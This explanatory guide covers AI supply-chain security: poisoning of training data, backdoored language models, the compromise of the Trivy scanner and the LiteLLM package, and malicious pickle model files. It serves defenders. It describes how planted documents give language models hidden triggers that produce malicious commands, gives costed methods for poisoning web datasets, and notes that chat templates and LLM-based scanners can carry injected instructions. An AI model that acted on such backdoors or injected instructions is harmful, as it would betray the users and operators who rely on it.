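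The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes poison without a trigger, which taught models to prefer one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison raised this preference by 19 percentage points in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model kept more of the effect. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they planted different behaviours and used different fine-tuning data. Still, a team should not count on clean fine-tuning to remove poison.

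### How bad content gets into a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to get poisoned content into well-known datasets. One targets datasets published as lists of web addresses and captions. If a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the original images with others, which teams then download. They calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in datasets such as LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million.

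Researchers bought some of the domains that image datasets link to, served no images from them, and counted the requests. Over six months, they saw more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate local test, replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

The other method targets snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order when it makes its official snapshots. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the bad version stays in the snapshot after an editor fixes the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, though they acknowledged that account bans and limits on editing would reduce the figure.

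Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training dataset. About 3.4% of the web pages in their sample had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one open data pipeline. Together, these rates give a success rate of about 0.13% of all pages, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset, which is feasible with automated posting. The 0.13% figure may be too high, because the researchers did not post on live sites, where bot protection could have stopped them.

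Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. The Australian Cyber Security Centre now cites joint reporting that attackers are poisoning AI training data, but its guidance does not describe a case.

### Allow-lists, hashes and change records

The table lists the usual checks in the order a team would apply them.

| Check | Attackers it can stop or expose | Attackers it misses |
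|---|---|---|
| Source allow-list | Outsiders with their own websites | Outsiders who can edit an approved site, approved suppliers, users |
| Hashes and versioned snapshots | Anyone who changes data after the first hash | Anyone whose data was bad before it |
| Signed change records | Intruders without a signing key | Authorised people who enter bad data |
| Duplicate and outlier detection | Anyone who repeats text or uses odd material | Anyone who writes varied, ordinary-looking examples |
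| Label audits | Labellers and users who mislabel many cases | Those who mislabel a few, or alter data but label it correctly |
| Trial training | Anyone whose data makes the model visibly worse | Anyone who plants a backdoor with an unknown trigger |

A *source allow-list* names the websites, suppliers and datasets from which a team accepts data; the team rejects everything else. This takes little effort and keeps out data from most strangers. But a listed domain may have changed owners since it was approved, and an approved site may publish text from strangers. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers of large language models can't easily use a short list because they need so much text, but a hospital that trains on its own scans can use one with almost no drawback.

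Hashes let a team detect images that have changed between indexing and download, if the publisher computes a hash for each image when first collecting it and distributes the hashes with the list. The team can then discard any image whose hash no longer matches, including one that a new owner of the domain has swapped. After the warning from Carlini and colleagues, several publishers added such hashes, including the publishers of LAION-400M.

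A hash can reveal changes to an image only if it is computed from the image itself. One earlier release in the LAION family had hashes of the web addresses and captions, which could not reveal changes to the images. Hashes computed too late can also miss tampering. The publisher of COYO-700M, another image dataset, took nearly a year to collect it, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains with 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Hashes computed that day could have recorded a new owner's replacements as the original images.

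Strict matching also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, which changes their hashes. *Perceptual hashes*, which stay the same after small changes, would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match one.

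A team can keep a *versioned snapshot* of its training data, a dated copy that nobody edits. Each change creates a new version with its own hashes, and the team records which version it used to train each model. If it later discovers poisoned data, it can find the affected models and return to an earlier version. The team should store the hashes where people who can edit the data cannot access them, or an intruder could replace both.

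Delaying the release of a public site's snapshot gives editors time to catch bad edits. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. They estimate that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

A *signed change record* lists who changed which examples and when, with the hashes before and after. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, nobody can delete an entry from the middle unnoticed. Signing prevents an intruder without a key from making a change that looks legitimate, but it doesn't stop a dishonest labeller who has a valid key and permission to use it. Access control determines who gets that permission. The team can still use the record afterwards to find every label that person entered. The Australian Cyber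 Security Centre notes that more complete tools for tracking a dataset's history are still in development.

### Searching the data itself

*Duplicate detection* removes identical or nearly identical examples, so it works against an attacker who pastes the same document in many places. It did not help against the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted, because their filter compared whole documents, and two different pages are still different documents when they contain the same comment.

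*Outlier detection* flags examples that differ from the rest, such as a scan that looks unlike others with the same label, or a document full of improbable words. It would probably flag the gibberish documents from the 2025 experiment. Some developers rewrite their data with another language model to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had written as natural text.

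Attackers can also choose triggers that are hard to detect. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so the attack needs no suspicious word. With 90 poisoned examples, it succeeded about 91% of the time on average. Hu and colleagues got their best results from ordinary-looking prose, and concluded that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker planted 25,000 documents, a filter that caught 99% of them would still miss 250. If the filter also wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would produce 250,000 false alarms in a dataset of 250 million documents.

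In a *label audit*, a second expert relabels a random sample without seeing the original labels. If a contractor has deliberately mislabelled 100 of 10,000 scans, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the contractor mislabelled only 10, the chance falls to about 26%. One wrong label doesn't prove bad intent, so the team should also compare labellers and look for errors that all point the same way or involve the same kind of image. An audit misses altured images with correct labels, and it is of little use for pretraining text, which mostly has no labels.

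User votes are also labels, and they come from people the team doesn't know. A team can hold the votes back before retraining, have its own staff rate a sample of the same answers, and limit how many votes count from one account. Since a few hundred examples can be enough for an attack, the limit mainly forces the attacker to open more accounts. Leaving user feedback out of training is safer, but the team then loses honest corrections.

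### Trial training

A team that suspects one data source can train one model with it and another without it, then compare them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a broader version, in which a team trains several models on different parts of the data and investigates any that behave differently. Comparing models this way works well for detecting general damage and any specific change the team thinks to test for.

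Trial training usually misses backdoors. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, against 58.3% for the clean model. On ordinary command-line requests without the trigger, the finished agents never produced the malicious command. Comparing models reveals the backdoor only if the tests include the trigger, which the team usually doesn't know. Trial training is more useful after an incident, when the team has seen the trigger and can work out which data source introduced the backdoor.

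Training a trial model on a small sample of the data can be misleading. If a source contains 250 poisoned documents, a 10% sample will contain about 25, well below the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor in the 2025 experiment. The trial model would then look clean while the full model had a backdoor. It should be safer to save money by training a smaller model on the whole suspect source, because the 600-million-parameter models learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents as the largest ones.

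### Data that was bad from the start

A hash check cannot detect scans that a labeller mislabelled before delivery, or a page that an outsider poisoned before the publisher first copied it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since their defence assumes the publisher's original list was clean.

A team can defend against such an attacker by comparing independent sources. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which forces the attacker to poison many of them. A hospital could have two labellers from different companies read the most important scans. Both methods make an attack harder, but the first discards rare examples and the second doubles the cost of labelling those scans.

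Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data before the defender inspects the data and the model. This advantage depends on the team keeping the exact data it used, so that it can search again when researchers describe a new kind of trigger, and on finding the poison before the attacker uses it. Some teams will instead look for the backdoor in the finished model, which is also difficult. Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data at web scale, and that it is more practical to control what the deployed agent can do, for example by running it in isolation and asking a person to confirm risky commands.

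## How are software dependencies and build systems checked?

In March 2026, attackers used a compromised security scanner to get malware into LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to language models from many companies. LiteLLM is a dependency of many other packages, meaning they need it to run, so a team could install the malware without having chosen LiteLLM. Such malware falls under the general rule on system vulnerabilities in Article 15(5).

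### From a scanner to a poisoned package

The scanner was Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many teams run it in their build systems, the machines and scripts that test, package and publish code. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers took a privileged access token from Trivy's own build system in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used this remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

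They also tampered with Trivy's "action", a ready-made step that teams add to their builds on the code-hosting site GitHub. Most teams refer to an action by a version tag, a label that its owner can move. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so even builds set to use an old version got the malware. It copied passwords and keys from the build machine. The normal scan still ran afterwards, so the output looked right.

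LiteLLM's build system also ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe the malicious Trivy gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They name three causes: the build did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained the credentials, which were long-lived.

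On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers download packages. They uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions stole cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so it could steal secrets even from a machine where no program used LiteLLM.

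### How long and how many?

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the most credible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its other numbers are consistent with that time. It received the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 minutes would have come before any report. PyPI also counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would be only 68,000 installs of any version in 40 minutes, but about 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs took the newest version, which fits the longer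 period. Teams checking their own logs should still use a wider window, because LiteLLM advises treating unpinned installs up to 16:00 UTC as suspect.

The number of exposed organisations is harder to establish. In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of 433,909 stolen files to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, linked about 434,000 files to more than 2,500 organisations. These figures do not count victims, because a match means only that a file seems to come from an organisation's systems, not that anyone used the stolen credentials (The Hacker News, 2026).

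Most of the exposure did not come from LiteLLM either. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that the attackers had collected data from 2,085 of them (95%) before 24 March, and so before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after Aqua says the tags were moved, so Trivy is the likely source for most of the 2,085 organisations. At most 103 of the organisations in the records were first exposed through LiteLLM. The full number may be higher, because the archive is only a sample and, according to GitGuardian (2026), many of the files do not identify their owner.

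According to The Hacker News, the company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account.

### Where the chain could have broken

| Link in the chain | Control that could have broken it | What the control leaves open |
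|---|---|---|
| Builds ran Trivy's action through moved tags | Pinning the action to a fixed commit | The action may download other, unpinned code |
| LiteLLM's build installed a malicious Trivy | Pinning Trivy by hash, or waiting before adopting a new version | A team can pin a bad version by mistake |
| Trivy could read the publishing credentials | Running scans in an isolated environment | The publishing step still needs a credential |
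| The malware sent the credentials out | Restricting outgoing traffic | Malware can use a site the build is allowed to reach |
| The attackers published with the stolen credentials | Credentials that expire within minutes | Malware in the publishing step can use one immediately |
| Users installed the new LiteLLM versions | Lock files with hashes, or a waiting period | Teams have to update eventually |

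Isolation would probably have helped LiteLLM most. A scanner needs to read code, but it doesn't need the password for publishing the package. If the scan had run on a separate machine without that password, the malicious version of Trivy could have stolen much less. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to split LiteLLM's build into four isolated parts: two for different kinds of tests, one for security scans and one for publishing.

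A traditional PyPI token works until somebody revokes it, so the attackers could steal it and use it days later. Under PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, a project registers the build workflow that may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, the build platform confirms the workflow's identity to PyPI, which issues a token that soon expires. The build system then has no permanent publishing password for a scanner to find.

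Restricting outgoing traffic is useful but easier to get around. Field Effect, a security company, recommends it for build and scanning systems. The malicious Trivy sent its data to a misspelt version of Aqua's domain, which an allow-list of approved addresses would have blocked. If that failed and the malware had a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. Most builds that get their code from GitHub have to allow traffic to GitHub.

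### Pinning by hash and by commit

A Python project usually lists the packages it needs with a range of acceptable versions, or no version at all. The installer then chooses the newest version that fits and does the same for each package's own dependencies. Two installs a day apart can therefore produce different software.

A lock file records one exact result of this process. It lists every package, including the indirect dependencies, with its version and the hash of the file. A shortened entry for the last LiteLLM release before the attack would look like this:

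```
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e...
```

On the next install, the installer downloads this version, computes its hash and stops if it differs from the recorded one. A team with this entry would not have received 1.82.7, because the installer would not have looked for a newer version. The hash also protects the team if someone replaces the file for 1.82.6. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not create a real lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

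LiteLLM's experience provides some evidence that pinning works. The maintainers say that the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program with its dependencies, was unaffected because its build pins those dependencies. Similarly, BoostSecurity Labs' *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) lists Trivy images as unaffected if users had referred to them by digest, the hash of the image.

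Build actions need pinning too. Git, which stores most source code, identifies each commit (a saved state of a project) by a hash of its contents and history. Someone can move a tag to a different commit but cannot change the code behind a commit's hash. The attackers copied authors' names, dates and messages from the original commits, so the moved tags looked normal in the project's history. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to them. Aqua now tells users to pin actions to the full commit hash.

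As with datasets, a hash recorded after tampering matches the tampered file, so the check passes. If a developer had updated the lock file at noon on 24 March, the file could have recorded the malicious version of LiteLLM. Later installs would have tried to download that version until PyPI removed it, and a company with its own copy of PyPI's packages might have continued to serve it. Each lock file update therefore deserves a review that includes changes to indirect dependencies.

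### What a build attestation proves

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a package was built, which the package's hash alone doesn't show. It lists the hash, the build system, and the repository and commit the code came from. A team checks the hash and the signature, then compares the build system and repository with the ones it expects.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework that grades how much such a statement can be trusted. Its build levels are cumulative, and a project with none of the protections is at level 0.

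| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a record of how it made the package | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Malicious build steps that try to forge the record or interfere with another build |

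Attestations could have exposed the March releases if LiteLLM had already been using them. LiteLLM's initial evidence suggested that the attackers had bypassed its build and uploaded the files directly to PyPI, so the files would have had no valid attestation from the usual workflow. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, which supports these attestations, only after the attack, so a missing one would not have looked unusual. A simpler warning sign was that the two versions had no matching release on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*.

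A second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, produced malicious packages that were properly signed. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project's protections by then included Trusted Publishers, signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. The team had temporarily relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could release fixes every day. On 21 October, attackers used tokens stolen from three engineers to change the release workflow and had the release approved through a second engineer's account. GitGuardian traces the theft to an administrative key that the team had accidentally published in May and never revoked.

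The changed workflow took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen, and built the malware into the packages. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build record for the container image listed the lookalike repository. An automatic check that compared this name with the correct one would have rejected the image, but a check of only the signature's validity would not have.

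The SLSA build levels would not have prevented this attack, because they do not cover who may change a project's source or workflow. SLSA has a newer, separate set of levels for source code, but even those depend on the project controlling its owners' accounts, and one of the stolen tokens belonged to an owner.

### When the build itself is the way in

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes a widely used package for detecting objects in images, began in the build process. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reported that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The company removed both versions and released a clean one, but users soon reported malware in 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

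The attacker first got in through the project's automated workflow on GitHub, although TechRadar described the attack as a break-in to an account. The workflow ran when outsiders proposed changes to the code, and it inserted the name of the proposed branch into a command. The attacker put commands in that name, and the build system executed them. PyPI now advises projects to avoid workflows that outsiders can trigger, and to treat any text from outsiders as data that the build must never execute.

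The malicious LiteLLM package in the March attack did not come from the project's normal build, and an attestation could have revealed that. But the first malicious Ultralytics packages came from the project's real workflow, so an attestation would have correctly named the project's repository. A better check is to compare the package with the source code it was supposedly built from. LiteLLM's maintainers did this after the attack for every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found no malicious changes. The comparison is harder for compiled code, because two untampered builds of the same source can produce different files unless the project has made its build reproducible.

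### Vulnerability scanning

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in a project with their versions and looks them up in databases of known problems. OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of `litellm` as affected by the March attack, so a scanner that checks OSV reports a match if it finds either version.

This works well for problems that somebody has already reported. On the morning of 24 March, the malicious versions were spreading before there was any record of them to match, so a scan could have missed them. Some scanners also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a package that reads password files during installation, but attackers can disguise this behaviour and legitimate packages can trigger false alarms.

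A scan also covers only what is installed now. If a build machine used LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March and a newer version in April, a scan in May will find nothing wrong, although the attackers may still have the machine's credentials. The team needs its old lock files and build logs to find out which version the machine used at the time. It then has to replace every credential the machine could reach, even if the package has already been removed.

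Security tools added to a build, such as the vulnerability scanner Trivy, are also dependencies. They often have broad access to code and secrets, and they need the same pinning and isolation as other dependencies.

### Bills of materials for software and models

When a package is compromised, as LiteLLM was, a company first has to find out which of its systems contain it. The company can search quickly if each system has a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components, including indirect dependencies. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

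CycloneDX and SPDX both began with ordinary software and later added AI. In 2023, CycloneDX added machine learning models and datasets as component types, along with a "model card" for details such as architecture, intended use and test results. SPDX followed in 2024 with separate profiles for AI and datasets. It can also record relationships between components, such as which dataset a model was trained on.

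For the hospital's X-ray model, a simplified entry might contain the following (all values are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name, version and type | chest-xray-classifier 3.2, machine learning model |
| Supplier | The hospital's imaging vendor |
| Hash of the weights | SHA-256: 9f2c...71ab |
| Base model | general-image-model 1.4, with its own hash |
| Training data | Radiology snapshot of 4 May 2026, with its own hash |
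| Software | Every package in the lock file used for training |
| Test result | Finds 94% of confirmed pneumonia cases in the test set |
| Known limit | Not tested on children |

If the hospital discovers tampering in the May snapshot, or the maker of the base model withdraws version 1.4, the hospital can use this record to identify its affected models, which it couldn't do with an ordinary list of software packages.

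A bill of materials doesn't show whether a component is safe, and it may be wrong. The vendor fills in the training data entry, and the hospital can't confirm from the finished weights that the vendor used the listed snapshot. Staff still have to check the model file's signature and scan the file for malicious code. Lists also tend to leave out build tools. Trivy was not part of LiteLLM's finished package, so a list of the package's components would not have included it. CycloneDX and SPDX can both record how a team built something, but the team has to collect that information during the build.

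### Old vulnerabilities and new malware

Pinning protects a team from bad future releases, but it also keeps existing flaws in place. A lock file with LiteLLM 1.82.6 kept out the March malware. If a researcher then finds a serious flaw in 1.82.6, the team will keep installing the flawed version until somebody changes the lock file. A team that never updates its pinned packages will gradually accumulate known vulnerabilities, which attackers may already have tools to exploit.

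The usual compromise is to update regularly, but with a delay. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores a new release for a set period, and gives three days as an example. The recent attacks suggest even a short delay helps. PyPI quarantined the March versions of LiteLLM in under three hours, a related malicious release of the package Telnyx in under four, and the October version of LiteLLM in under two. Aqua also says its commercial product escaped the Trivy attack partly because it adopts new open-source versions late.

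This evidence somewhat overstates how well cooldowns work, because it comes from attacks that people noticed quickly. SOCRadar says the March malware was discovered because a bug overloaded the machines it infected. Quieter malware could have lasted longer than three days. A cooldown also depends on someone else examining or installing the package first. It would not have helped against Trivy's moved tags, which made years-old version names point to new code.

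Security fixes need a faster process than other updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. The team can let the tool prepare a new lock file, run its tests in an isolated environment without production passwords, and have someone review the changes before release. The urgency depends on the flaw. If it lets anyone on the internet into the hospital's server, the team should install the fix the same day or disconnect the server until it can. If the flaw is in a feature the hospital has turned off, waiting three days is usually less risky than installing the fix immediately.

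## How can a team check that a model file is authentic and safe to load?

A team can check where a model came from by verifying its signature, and can avoid most of the risk of loading it by choosing a file format that contains no code. It needs to do both. Article 15(5) lists model poisoning among the attacks it covers, so a provider that builds on a downloaded model also needs evidence that it received the original.

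### Why opening a model can run code

Many Python programs save models with pickle, a format built into the language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python runs them in order when it opens the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of instruction that attackers can misuse: those that import a function from a software library, call it, or alter an existing object.

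A legitimate pickle file might import a function that builds a table of numbers, then call it with the model's weights. A malicious one can import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command the attacker chose. That command can run while the file is loading, with the same access to files and passwords as the account that opened it, so checking the file after opening it is too late.

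The ordinary save function in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, relies on pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists this function and the Python tools joblib and dill among the methods that let an attacker insert code. A file's name does not reliably show whether it contains pickle instructions, since a file ending in `.bin` may or may not contain them.

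Safetensors is a newer format that stores only tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model's weights, and a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything. A bug in the loading program could still give an attacker a way in, but developers can fix a bug, whereas pickle runs code by design.

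Safetensors protects only the weights file. A download may also contain Python scripts that define an unusual architecture or prepare the inputs, and these scripts can run any code, whatever format the weights are in. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which the configuration file led the loading library to a malicious pickle file. Language models also often come with a chat template, which is code that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. Someone who alters the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation. Teams should review all these files as they would review code, and refuse to run a downloaded script that nobody has read.

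### How common are pickle files?

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. All dated from between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The researchers found pickle-based models in 929 repositories (9.3%), including one model with 7.2 million monthly downloads. Publishers of these models included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

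*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reported a much higher figure, with 59% of 22,834 model files on Hugging Face in unsafe formats. That study counted files instead of repositories and treated every format except safetensors as unsafe. The 2026 study covered only pickle, and only in new and popular repositories, so the two figures don't show a fall from 59% to 9.3%.

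*PickleBall* (2025), which also proposes a safer loader, reports that Hugging Face repositories with both pickle and safetensors copies of a model are downloaded 1.70 billion times a month. Developers often keep the pickle copy after converting a model so that older software can still load it. A team that has chosen safetensors should therefore set its loading software to reject pickle, or it may load the older copy without noticing.

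### What scanners find and miss

A typical model scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. It then compares those functions with a deny-list of known dangerous ones, an allow-list of known safe ones, or both. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41. One of the 41 gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. Its page described a language model with about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was about 10 kB. The model had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it.

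They found the 41 with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs a model in isolation and records its system calls. The comparison therefore could not reveal any malicious model that ModelShield missed. In a separate check of 10,000 models, ModelShield caught only five of the eight malicious ones that the older scanners had flagged, so the true total is probably higher than 41. Running a model also shows only what it does during the test, so this method may miss malware that activates only on a certain date or input.

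False alarms are a bigger daily problem than missed malware. In that check of 10,000 models, the four older scanners together flagged 565, or about 70 false alarms for every malicious model. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most used an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. Staff who see this many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

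Attackers can also test a file against public scanners before they upload it. Ali and Case tried 29 published ways of disguising a malicious model against four scanners, and no scanner caught them all. Some disguises replace a forbidden function with a less familiar one that has the same effect. Others package the file so that the machine learning framework can read it but the scanner can't. Pradhan and colleagues report that their attacks evaded ten scanners and four hubs, though not every attack evaded every scanner. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pickle file is safe.

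Newer scanners check how a file uses a function as well as which function it imports. DITTO, a scanner from Qin and colleagues, traces the file's instructions without executing the risky ones, then uses a language model to assess their purpose. On its developers' own benchmark, it detected all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. These results are much better than those of older scanners, but DITTO passes part of the untrusted file to a language model, so an attacker might try prompt injection against the scanner.

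### Why an allow-list is stronger than a deny-list

A deny-list has to include every function an attacker could misuse, in Python itself and in every library on the computer, and each new library can add more. An allow-list needs only the functions needed to rebuild legitimate models, and it rejects everything else, including tricks that nobody has thought of yet. A gap in a deny-list lets malware through unnoticed, whereas the user notices at once if a gap in an allow-list stops a harmless model from loading.

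Ali and Case compared several tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. ModelScan, which uses a deny-list, missed nine malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. *PickleBall*'s loader, which creates a separate allow-list for each machine learning library, blocked all 84 malicious models but also rejected 51 harmless ones. A team that needs one of those 51 will be tempted to turn off the protection, so it should have a safer way to make exceptions.

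PyTorch's loading function now applies an allow-list by default, through a setting called `weights_only`. This is a large improvement, but not a guarantee. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a bug in versions before 2.10.0 that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. Pradhan and colleagues also got an attack past this loader. An allow-list works only if the approved libraries on the computer are intact, so it depends on how well the team checks its software packages.

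If a team has to use a pickle file, it should open it with an up-to-date version of PyTorch on an isolated machine that stores no passwords and has no network access. It can then save the weights in the safetensors format and use only that copy.

### Look-alike repositories and abandoned names

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but told users to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that started the download was named as if it verified a checksum.

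The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine. Scanning the weights would not have caught the malware, because it came through the script. Following the link to the model from the developer's own website is safer.

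An attacker can also take over a genuine model's name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and its own name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted the account. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old name, and software that requested the model by name would download the replacement.

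If an owner deletes the account, requests for the model fail until someone reuses the name, so users have a chance to notice. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new location. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model without any interruption, which makes the change harder to notice.

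Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. In each test, the researchers took over an abandoned name, and their replacement model gave them access to the environment where it ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with reusable names. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Anyone who downloads a model by name alone may still be at risk.

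Fixing the revision protects against a takeover. Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, so a developer can pin a model to a commit hash, just as with a build action (the names and hash here are invented):

```
from_pretrained("ImagingVendor/chest-xray", revision="4be17c09...")
```

An attacker who registers the name ImagingVendor can copy the model's description but can't practically create a different model with the same commit hash. A request for that hash then fails instead of loading the wrong model. As with a lock file, the developer has to record the hash before any tampering. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning and verifying the model, then keeping a copy in the team's own storage. The copy also protects the team if the original disappears.

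### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A commit hash identifies a version of a model but does not prove who made it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a signature format that does, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how one signature can cover all of a model's files:

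1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file, including the configuration.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. The recipient's tool checks the signature against the identity the recipient expects, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

Signing the files together prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with the configuration of another version. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that the manifest has a separate hash for each file so that the tool can process several large files at once, and so that a user who needs only the safetensors copy can verify it without the pickle copy.

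Suppose the vendor of the hospital's X-ray model signs a folder of three files. An intruder at the download site then edits the configuration to swap the labels "healthy" and "pneumonia". The hospital's tool would make these comparisons (the hashes are invented):

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 71c0...e4 | 71c0...e4 | Match |
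| config.json | a95d...18 | 03fe...7b | No match |
| preprocessing.json | 5d22...9c | 5d22...9c | Match |

The manifest is still the vendor's original, so its signature is valid, and the weights are intact. The tool rejects the model because the hash of `config.json` does not match the one in the manifest.

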